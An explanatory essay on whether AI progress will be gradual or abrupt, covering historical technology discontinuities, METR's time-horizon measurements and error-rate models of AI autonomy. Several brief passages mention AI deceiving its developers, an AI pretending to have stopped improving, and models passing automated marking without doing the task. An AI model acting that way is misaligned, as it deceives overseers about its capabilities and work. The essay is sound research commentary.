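AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) is the main attempt to find out how often technologies jump. Its researchers looked for inventions that seemed abrupt, chose ways to measure them and compared each new record with the earlier trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the researchers call it a 95-year discontinuity.

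*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 fields and found 88 discontinuities worth at least ten years of progress, 39 of which were worth a century or more. Many of these appeared in records too patchy for a surprising new data point to mean much. Only ten events, each described in the paper, produced a jump of at least a century from a clear earlier trend.

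| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | about 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | about 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | about 230 |
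| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of a bridge span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic, 1987 | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

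Some of these jumps happened because a new technology couldn't do the task at all until it had improved past a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, a speed that the fastest ocean liners averaged by 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes kept getting faster for another 16 years before one could cross without stopping, and that one was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks that a careful observer could have predicted the missile's jump, because a ballistic missile must travel very fast to cross an ocean at all and rocket speeds were already rising quickly. Byrnes's new method would cause a similar jump if it really were useless until it was almost complete.

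Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for the kind of jump that proponents of a hard takeoff describe. They drew on a newly discovered source of energy and needed a critical mass of material to work. By the time scientists recognised that they were possible, it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale, and the United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 money. Even so, AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, as one would expect if the economic reply were right.

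Other jumps reflected unusual ambition more than technical progress. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea, and its owners never filled its holds. The Paris Gun could shoot 25 miles into the air but was barely accurate enough to hit a city reliably.

Jumps were most common in measures that were nobody's main goal. Grace counted 4.6 discontinuities per trend in the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, compared with 0.7 in the other 22. This supports Christiano's claim that progress is gradual in the things people are trying to improve. Some famous inventions did not count as jumps. Syphilis deaths in the United States did not get as much as ten years ahead of their earlier trend when penicillin arrived. AlexNet,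 the program that made neural networks popular for image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend.

The base rate of large jumps depends on whether one counts by years or by progress. Grace found about one large, clear jump per thousand years of each trend, which gives a chance of about 2% in any twenty years. But these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the trends. The second figure is probably more relevant to a takeoff, which would involve a great deal of progress in a short time.

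Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump. The survey also found that 32% of trends had at least one large, clear jump. A comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate attempt to estimate a base rate, makes the same point about that figure, since the trends had passed two rounds of selection before anyone measured them.

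AI Impacts had earlier concluded that no argument it knew of raised the chance of a large jump in AI above a very low base rate, though it considered the question open. Grace concluded from the finished survey that jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

A good reason not to apply these rates directly to AI is that measuring jumps in years makes them look small in a field that moves quickly. At the recent rate on the Remote Labor Index, one year of progress is about 530 Elo points, enough to raise a success rate from 50% to about 95%. A single jump of that size could put many people out of work, but the survey counts only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress.

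The size of a jump also depends on the curve that people expected. AI Impacts normally assumed that a trend would continue in a straight line or grow by a constant percentage. The size of British warships had been growing faster than that, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early instead of 400. About forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. If AI progress is speeding up in a similar way, a step that looks like a jump on a straight-line forecast may be on schedule.

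A jump may also be followed by faster progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, one large jump in AI would be a reason to expect much faster progress afterwards, even without a second jump.

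### Why the two sides rarely persuade each other

A person could believe without contradiction that AI will become more capable gradually but learn to deceive people all at once. But Kulveit (2022) observes in *Continuity Assumptions* that people who expect continuity in one respect tend to expect it in others, including the speed of takeoff and how generally an AI can reason.

People who expect a jump tend to divide AI systems into weak, harmless ones and strong, deadly ones, and they expect safety methods that work on the first kind to fail on the second. People who expect gradual progress look for systems in between, such as an AI that tries to deceive its developers but does it badly, which would give the developers a chance to learn from the attempt.

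In the comments on Kulveit's post, a critic asks whether a smooth climb from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours would differ in practice from a jump. Kulveit thinks it would, because developers watching closely could stop the training partway. The critic replies that even two years would probably be wasted, since competition would keep anyone from pausing. Another commenter adds that an AI might pretend to have stopped improving at about human level. By this point they agree about the shape of the curve and disagree about how people and AI systems would behave during the climb.

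Kulveit suspects that the underlying intuitions come from how people do mathematics. These intuitions build up over a lifetime of technical work, so a single new fact hardly changes them, and clever people can usually reinterpret it to fit what they already believed. If so, someone who is convinced by all four arguments for a jump, or by all four replies, may be relying on the same intuition each time.

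## How the length of tasks AI can do alone is measured

The best-known measurement of AI's progress towards working alone is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced for METR in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They rated each AI by the length of the tasks it could complete, counted in the time a person would need. This is easier for an outsider to understand than a test score of 60%, because most people can picture a job that takes a programmer four hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the resulting chart helped to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

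### METR's procedure

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. The easiest tasks, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take a person a few seconds. The hardest take about 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one of these, which is to fix the program that steers a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip. In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026).

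METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A typical task gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.

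The AI attempts each task six times, with tools for running code and limits on time and the amount of text. Staff check the runs for cheating, because the AI can sometimes pass the automated marking without doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. If p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs, the curve is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

The left side is the log-odds of success. α depends on how capable the model is, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. This is the same S-curve that describes a chess program's results, with task length in place of the opponent's rating. The 50% time horizon is the value of t where the curve passes 50%, and METR also reads the curve at 80%. Like Epoch AI's index, the calculation doesn't use release dates.

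METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with the results, explains that the time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person. People often mistake it for how long an AI can work unattended. When an AI completes a task, it is usually several times faster than a person, so a model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in one hour. Spending a whole day on a ten-minute problem doesn't show that a model can do day-long tasks. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

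An AI with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance on any particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks 1.5 to 3 hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

In December 2025, METR published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the longest it had measured. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two figures are enough to reconstruct the curve.

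The chance of success falls from 80% on 27-minute tasks to 50% on 289-minute tasks, which are 3.42 doublings longer. The log-odds fall from ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39, to zero, so the slope β is 1.39 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.4 per doubling. A 16-hour task is another 1.73 doublings longer, which lowers the log-odds to −0.70 and the chance of success to 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.70), or about one in three.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
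|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden change at 4 hours 49 minutes. It can do some tasks that take a person a working week and fails some that take a minute.

The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but METR doesn't publish such figures. In a note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost all of them free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

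A related weakness of the 80% horizon is that it can fall when a model gets better at long tasks, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and the improvement can flatten all of it. This may explain why the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Someone who can check the results and discard the failures would see rapid progress over those months, but an employer who needs reliable work would hardly have noticed a change.

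### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The table gives 50% horizons for some of the leading models, with 95% confidence intervals for two of the most recent. Most of the horizons come from the enlarged set of tasks, but the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is the one published in December 2025.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
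| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled almost fifteen times in seven years. METR (2026) puts the long-run doubling time at 196 days. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, which is about 20% faster than the old tasks had suggested for the same years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts recent growth even higher, at roughly tenfold a year compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing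 power and can no longer be expanded so quickly.

On a chart where each doubling takes up the same height, this growth is close to a straight line. It also matches Epoch AI's index fairly well. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The best score rose nearly 12 points between December 2024 and November 2025, which would mean each doubling took a little under five months.

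None of the steps between these models comes close to a hard takeoff. The eightfold rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was three doublings, or about nineteen months of progress at the long-run rate. Claude Opus 4.6 doubled GPT-5.2's horizon after two months, a doubling that would normally have taken about four months.

METR fitted a straight line, an exponential curve and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date to the time horizons of models released up to March 2025. The exponential fitted best. METR saw no sign of a slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. The fit describes only past models, so it doesn't settle whether the horizon could one day become infinite.

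### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the task length at which an AI fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the AI fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. When a model starts to solve these, too few failures remain to locate its limit precisely, so the top of the confidence interval rises sharply. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to eight or twenty.

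The 14 and a half hours that Becker mentioned was METR's first estimate. METR (2026) found in March that its software had been applying an unintended penalty when it fitted the curves. Correcting this lowered the model's estimate to about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Two months later, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

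Some readers concluded that Mythos had exceeded what the chart could measure. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. Naam put the 80% horizon for Mythos at about four hours. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, because METR changed the tasks and corrected the fitting between the two measurements.

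The 16-hour limit matters for the takeoff debate because the chart can no longer show a large jump. The result for Mythos, "at least 16 hours", could mean a true horizon of 20 hours, which would be roughly on trend. It could also mean 100 hours, which would be about three doublings above Claude Opus 4.6, or a year of progress in two months.

METR could restore the chart by adding longer tasks, but these are expensive. It pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee points out that many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

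On 20 November 2026, METR released an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. They added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did less well at work that needs judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

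Another approach compares costs. In July 2026, METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, after volunteers had already made that training very fast. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would buy about 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour. This measure counts partial success, but the estimate of human costs is very uncertain.

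### Whether each doubling is an equal step

A straight line on METR's chart means steady progress only if each doubling of task length adds about the same difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using METR's data on 26 AI models and all 228 tasks. They assumed no particular relationship between length and difficulty, except that longer tasks are never easier on average. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

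Much of the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell within this easy stretch, so it probably took less improvement than the chart suggests. The later rise from 40 minutes to 16 hours fell within a harder one. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, AI progress may have sped up after 2024 by more than the horizons show.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does for temperature. A bend or jump in any chart may therefore come from the scale rather than from a change in AI progress. This equally weakens arguments for a smooth takeoff that rely on the shape of METR's line and arguments for a jump that rely on a bend in it.

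The exact horizons are also uncertain because the estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with this uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the rate of growth. The main risk to the estimated growth rate is an error that increases with task length, which could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people.

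Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace workers. He objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that the tasks are unrealistic because, for example, hardly any carry a heavy penalty for mistakes and none involve working with others. METR admits most of this. Its researchers have also found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A METR author estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

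### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Two AI companies have begun to publish how often AI succeeds at their own researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts tasks by the estimated time a person would need. An AI classifier judges whether the agent (a model that works through a task with tools) succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out cases where the outcome is uncertain. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In November, an update under the same main title gave estimated success rates for agents working on their own.

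| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is a gain of roughly 180 Elo points on the shorter tasks and 220 on the longer ones in seven months. Chess programs improved at about an eighth of that rate.

Placing the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing METR's curve through them turns these rates into a rough time horizon. The 50% horizon comes to about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The horizon therefore grew nearly as fast as on METR's tasks, but it was much shorter. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents were about as good at the company's real work as GPT-5 had been at METR's original tasks fourteen months earlier.

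Naam finds a wider gap at an 80% success rate. From the companies' data, he calculates that AI reaches that rate on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for faulty tools and unclear or impossible requests. Estimates that extend METR's chart with scores from Epoch AI's index are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer.

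Part of this gap arises because METR counts the time of testers who are new to each task, while OpenAI counts the time of researchers who know their own code. Naam acknowledges that an expert might be as much as ten times faster than a newcomer. With a tenfold difference, OpenAI's 16 minutes would be nearly three hours on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold.

The rest probably comes from the work itself. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. AI did substantially worse when METR's researchers judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic marking. Hong (2026) reports a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, although two had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

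Naam also argues that performance in practice is falling further behind the charts, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Extending the rough curves above to 80% gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. This supports him, but it extrapolates far beyond the tasks the curves are based on. A 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 20 months if performance in practice improved as fast as METR's chart shows, but the delay will keep getting longer if reliable performance is growing as slowly as these figures suggest.

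OpenAI's figures give some support to the smooth view. The 46% success rate in October was an average over very uneven abilities. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Like an average of many tests, the overall rate can rise gradually even if agents improve quickly at each kind of work.

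However, the researchers' choice of tasks could make progress look smoother than it is. OpenAI warns that the researchers may have given the models different tasks as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. If a new model could suddenly do much harder work, researchers would soon give it that work, and its success rate might barely change.

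## Whether autonomy can become unbounded or only approach a limit

METR's main chart can't measure time horizons much above sixteen hours, so arguments about what comes next rest more on reasoning than on data. Some forecasters expect the time horizon to become infinite on a definite date, after which AI could work alone on tasks of any length. On a chart, this would be a finite-time blow-up, a curve that gets steeper until it is vertical. Others expect AI to come ever closer to full autonomy without reaching it, because it will always make some mistakes, and in a long enough task one of them will ruin the work. Mathematicians call both patterns asymptotic, so someone who says that AI is approaching full autonomy asymptotically could mean either one.

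### The argument for an infinite horizon

The argument appears in an appendix to METR's original paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Suppose an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every task human experts can do, however long, with at least an 80% chance of success on each. Its 80% horizon is then infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, because doubling a finite number gives another finite number. The horizon would therefore have to grow faster than exponentially at some point, and it would reach infinity when the AGI came out. The AGI need not be arbitrarily capable, because it only has to do what human experts can do.

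Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives a reason to expect autonomy to become unbounded. He imagines an AI that almost never fails at jobs that take a professional ten years. He thinks it would be strange if this AI could not also do 160-year jobs and needed four more doublings over two more years to do so. He reasons that an AI that can do tasks only up to some length must lack a skill that only longer tasks require. One-hour tasks require many skills that six-minute tasks don't, but ten-day tasks require few that one-day tasks don't. If AI acquires the missing skills at a steady rate, each doubling of the task length it can handle should take less time than the last, until no missing skills are left.

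Many skills come in degrees, rather than being something an AI either has or lacks. An AI's planning might be half as good as a person's, then equally good, then twice as good, and each improvement might let it manage longer tasks while still leaving some tasks too long for it. The skills for very long tasks may also be harder to learn, because complete records of ten-year projects are rare, while examples of one-hour tasks are plentiful. Memory is another possible obstacle, since standard language models need much more computing power to process longer texts. This obstacle isn't fundamental, because people don't need ten times as much memory to run a ten-year project as to run a one-year project.

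METR's data contain something like the pattern Kokotajlo describes, at much shorter task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small improvement can take an AI from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks. If difficulty also stopped rising beyond, say, a year, a small improvement could take an AI from one-year tasks to tasks of any length. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why longer tasks should continue the present pattern, and difficulty could rise unusually slowly or unusually fast over the next range of lengths.

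METR's argument also depends on AGI arriving, a condition the appendix states as "if such systems are ever developed", so it can't show that AGI will arrive, or when. Someone who thought a horizon of a few years would be enough for AGI, and then learns that it has to be infinite, has learned that the target is further away. The argument is therefore no reason to expect AGI sooner than the exponential trend implies, though some people take it as one. A forecast of faster growth needs a separate reason, such as Kokotajlo's point about skills.

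The horizon could also become infinite without any leap in ability. Suppose one model's success rate falls as tasks get longer and levels off at 49%, while its successor's levels off at 51%. The older model might have a 50% horizon of a week. The newer one has an infinite horizon, although it succeeds only two more times in every hundred attempts. Similarly, if people had rated chess programs by how long a grandmaster must think about each move to beat them, that number would have become infinite not long after Deep Blue's victory, while Elo ratings kept rising at their usual pace. An infinite horizon on METR's chart would therefore not by itself prove a hard takeoff.

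### The argument from mistakes

The case for a ceiling starts from a simple model by Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposed that an AI has the same chance of ruining its work in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. If λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the error rate per hour and t is the length of the task in hours, then

success rate = e^(−λt)

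50% horizon = ln 2 ÷ λ

Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, so Ord calls the 50% horizon the AI's half-life. A 16-hour horizon means an error rate, λ, of about 4.3% per hour. For a horizon of 80,000 hours, roughly the length of a career, the AI could make only one ruinous mistake in about 115,000 hours of work. The horizon is infinite only if λ is zero, which means the AI never makes a mistake it can't repair.

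Ord used the model to explain why an AI that can do a day's work can't produce two days' work simply by doing it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday. In the model, an hour's work has the same risk of failure whether it is treated as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces, provided the whole task fails if any piece fails.

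The formula also gives the price of reliability. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about a third, of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth, and each further nine, as in 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, the 99% horizon will reach any given length a little over two years after the 50% horizon does, and the 99.9% horizon will get there about fourteen months later. (Ord's own delays were longer, because he used the older doubling time of seven months.)

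AI's horizon can keep growing without limit even if it never becomes infinite. If the error rate halves every four months, it never reaches zero, but the horizon doubles every four months. The horizon is limited only if the error rate cannot fall below some level above zero. If the error rate could never fall below 0.1% per hour, for example, AI's 50% horizon could never exceed 693 hours, or about four months of work.

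### How well a constant error rate fits

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon was therefore about a quarter of the 50% horizon instead of the third that Ord's model predicts, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Claude Opus 4.5 fitted much worse. Its 50% horizon was 289 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR published a figure of 27 minutes, less than a tenth of the 50% horizon.

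An error in METR's software accounts for some of this gap. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the software accidentally applied a penalty that made every curve too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and generally lowered 80% horizons, which widened the difference between the two. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on AI's continuing need for human judgement, cites figures that METR reported in March 2026, the month it corrected the error. They put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about 55 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 20 minutes, a little over a third as long. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is therefore weaker evidence against Ord's model than it first appeared.

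Repeated attempts at the same task are harder to reconcile with a single constant error rate. On about two-thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, all six attempts ended the same way. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every one of these tasks, that would happen on only about 3% of them. Across METR's whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts all ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each attempt were an independent draw at the success rate given by the fitted curve.

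An AI's failures thus depend more on which task it gets than on bad luck along the way. The longer tasks in METR's collection also tend to be harder. One three-second question is which of four files is a shell script, and the answer is the one whose name ends in ".sh". One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times as fast by writing custom code for graphics processors. If AI fails the eight-hour task because it can't write that code, training might remove the obstacle altogether, whereas training can only make random slips among hundreds of steps rarer. The horizon mixes these two kinds of failure, but they lead to different forecasts, since only a missing skill is compatible with an eventual blow-up.

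A mixture of easy and hard tasks also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose AI has an error rate of 2% per hour on half of all tasks and 50% per hour on the other half.

| Task length | Success on the easier half | Success on the harder half | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 61% | 79% |
| 4 hours | 92% | 14% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 73% | 0% | 36% |

If every task had the same constant error rate, a 53% success rate at four hours would mean only 8% at sixteen. The overall success rate falls much more slowly, because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half of the tasks. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the AI becomes more careful as it works, although its error rate on any given task never changes.

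Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. In February 2026, however, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant error rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

success rate = e^(−(t ÷ s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines how the error rate changes during a task. The rate stays constant if k is 1, falls if k is less than 1 and rises if k is more than 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The next table compares these values for three workers who all have a 50% horizon of ten hours.

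| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical AI (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 1,000 hours | 0% | 0.002% | 2% |

People with the same 50% horizon as an AI would do worse than it on short tasks and much better on very long ones. Hamilton's curve fitted the data about as well as METR's but gave 99% horizons a twentieth as long. Ord concluded that nobody really knows the 99% horizons, though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

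Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that Hamilton's result can't show that AI makes fewer mistakes as a task goes on, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant error rate, could produce the same curve. Repeated attempts can help distinguish the two explanations. Two attempts at a one-hour task give the AI two hours in which to make mistakes, the same as one attempt at a two-hour task. If the error rate fell during a task, the AI would succeed in both short attempts less often than in the single long one, because the second short attempt would start again at the high early rate.

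Zhao found no good evidence of this in METR's data. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data sets, the results suggested the opposite, that error rates rise as a task goes on. In the newer data set, this finding disappeared when Zhao counted only tasks that people had been timed on. A rising rate could mean that early mistakes cause later ones, or just that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths to find out which.

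The constant-error model is therefore too simple, but the argument for a ceiling doesn't depend on it. Success also falls to zero on long enough tasks in Hamilton's curve, whatever the value of k, and in METR's curve, unless its slope is exactly zero and length makes no difference. However, the researchers chose these formulas because they fit tasks of up to about 30 hours. None of the formulas allows success to fall for a while and then level off above zero, so a good fit can't rule out that pattern.

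An AI's success rate can level off as tasks get longer even if the AI still makes mistakes. Suppose its rate of ruinous errors is 5% per hour in the first hour of a task and falls by a tenth with each further hour. The hourly rates would never add up to more than 0.5, so the AI would get through an endless task e^(−0.5), or 61%, of the time. Its 50% horizon would be infinite even though it would fail in 39% of attempts. This requires the error rate to fall much faster than it does in Hamilton's curves.

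### Catching mistakes and dividing the work

The error rate in these formulas counts only mistakes from which the AI doesn't recover, and AI has become better at recovering. METR's staff read samples of failed attempts for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. More than a third of GPT-4's 31 sampled failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, released about a year later. In another task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put new code in the wrong place, made the problem worse with several attempted fixes, and then succeeded by rewriting the whole file. But half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it.

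Better recovery from mistakes can greatly lengthen the horizon without making it infinite. Suppose an AI makes one serious mistake an hour. If it catches 90% of them, its 50% horizon is about seven hours, and if it catches 99%, the horizon is 69 hours. For a 50% horizon of 80,000 hours, it would have to catch all but about one in every 115,000 mistakes.

An AI has to recognise a mistake before it can correct it. METR's staff found that every model they examined often couldn't tell whether its solution was right unless it had a clear check, such as a program that tests the answer. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answer without first reasoning in writing. With reasoning switched on, the model Qwen3 remained fairly accurate even at the hundredth turn. But asking a model to reconsider its answers can make it replace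 correct ones with wrong ones, so more checking doesn't always reduce errors.

Dividing a task into parts can help even more than better recovery if someone can check each part. Suppose a job has 100 parts and an AI gets each part right 90% of the time. Without checks, it completes the job about once in 38,000 attempts. If a perfect check lets it try each part up to three times, it fails only one part in a thousand and completes the job 90% of the time. If the check misses one faulty part in ten, the success rate falls to about 31%, and improving the check would then help more than improving the AI's work.

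The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which METR's results from repeated attempts contradict. If GPT-5 fails a task every time, three tries are no better than one, and taking a vote among many copies doesn't help either. Dividing up the work helps most with random slips and does little about missing skills.

Many long jobs don't divide neatly. Software companies have long known that adding programmers to a project can slow it down, because the newcomers have to learn the project and everyone has to coordinate, so 160 people may not finish 160 years' work in one year. Copies of an AI would face some of the same problems. An AI with a modest time horizon may still do very large jobs if people or software can divide them into parts that are easy to check.

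### How reliable people are

If full autonomy requires perfection, people don't have it. When METR measured its human testers in the same way as the AI models, their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task. METR thinks this figure is too low because its pay scheme gave testers a reason to guess quickly or give up and move on, and some of them lacked the right expertise.

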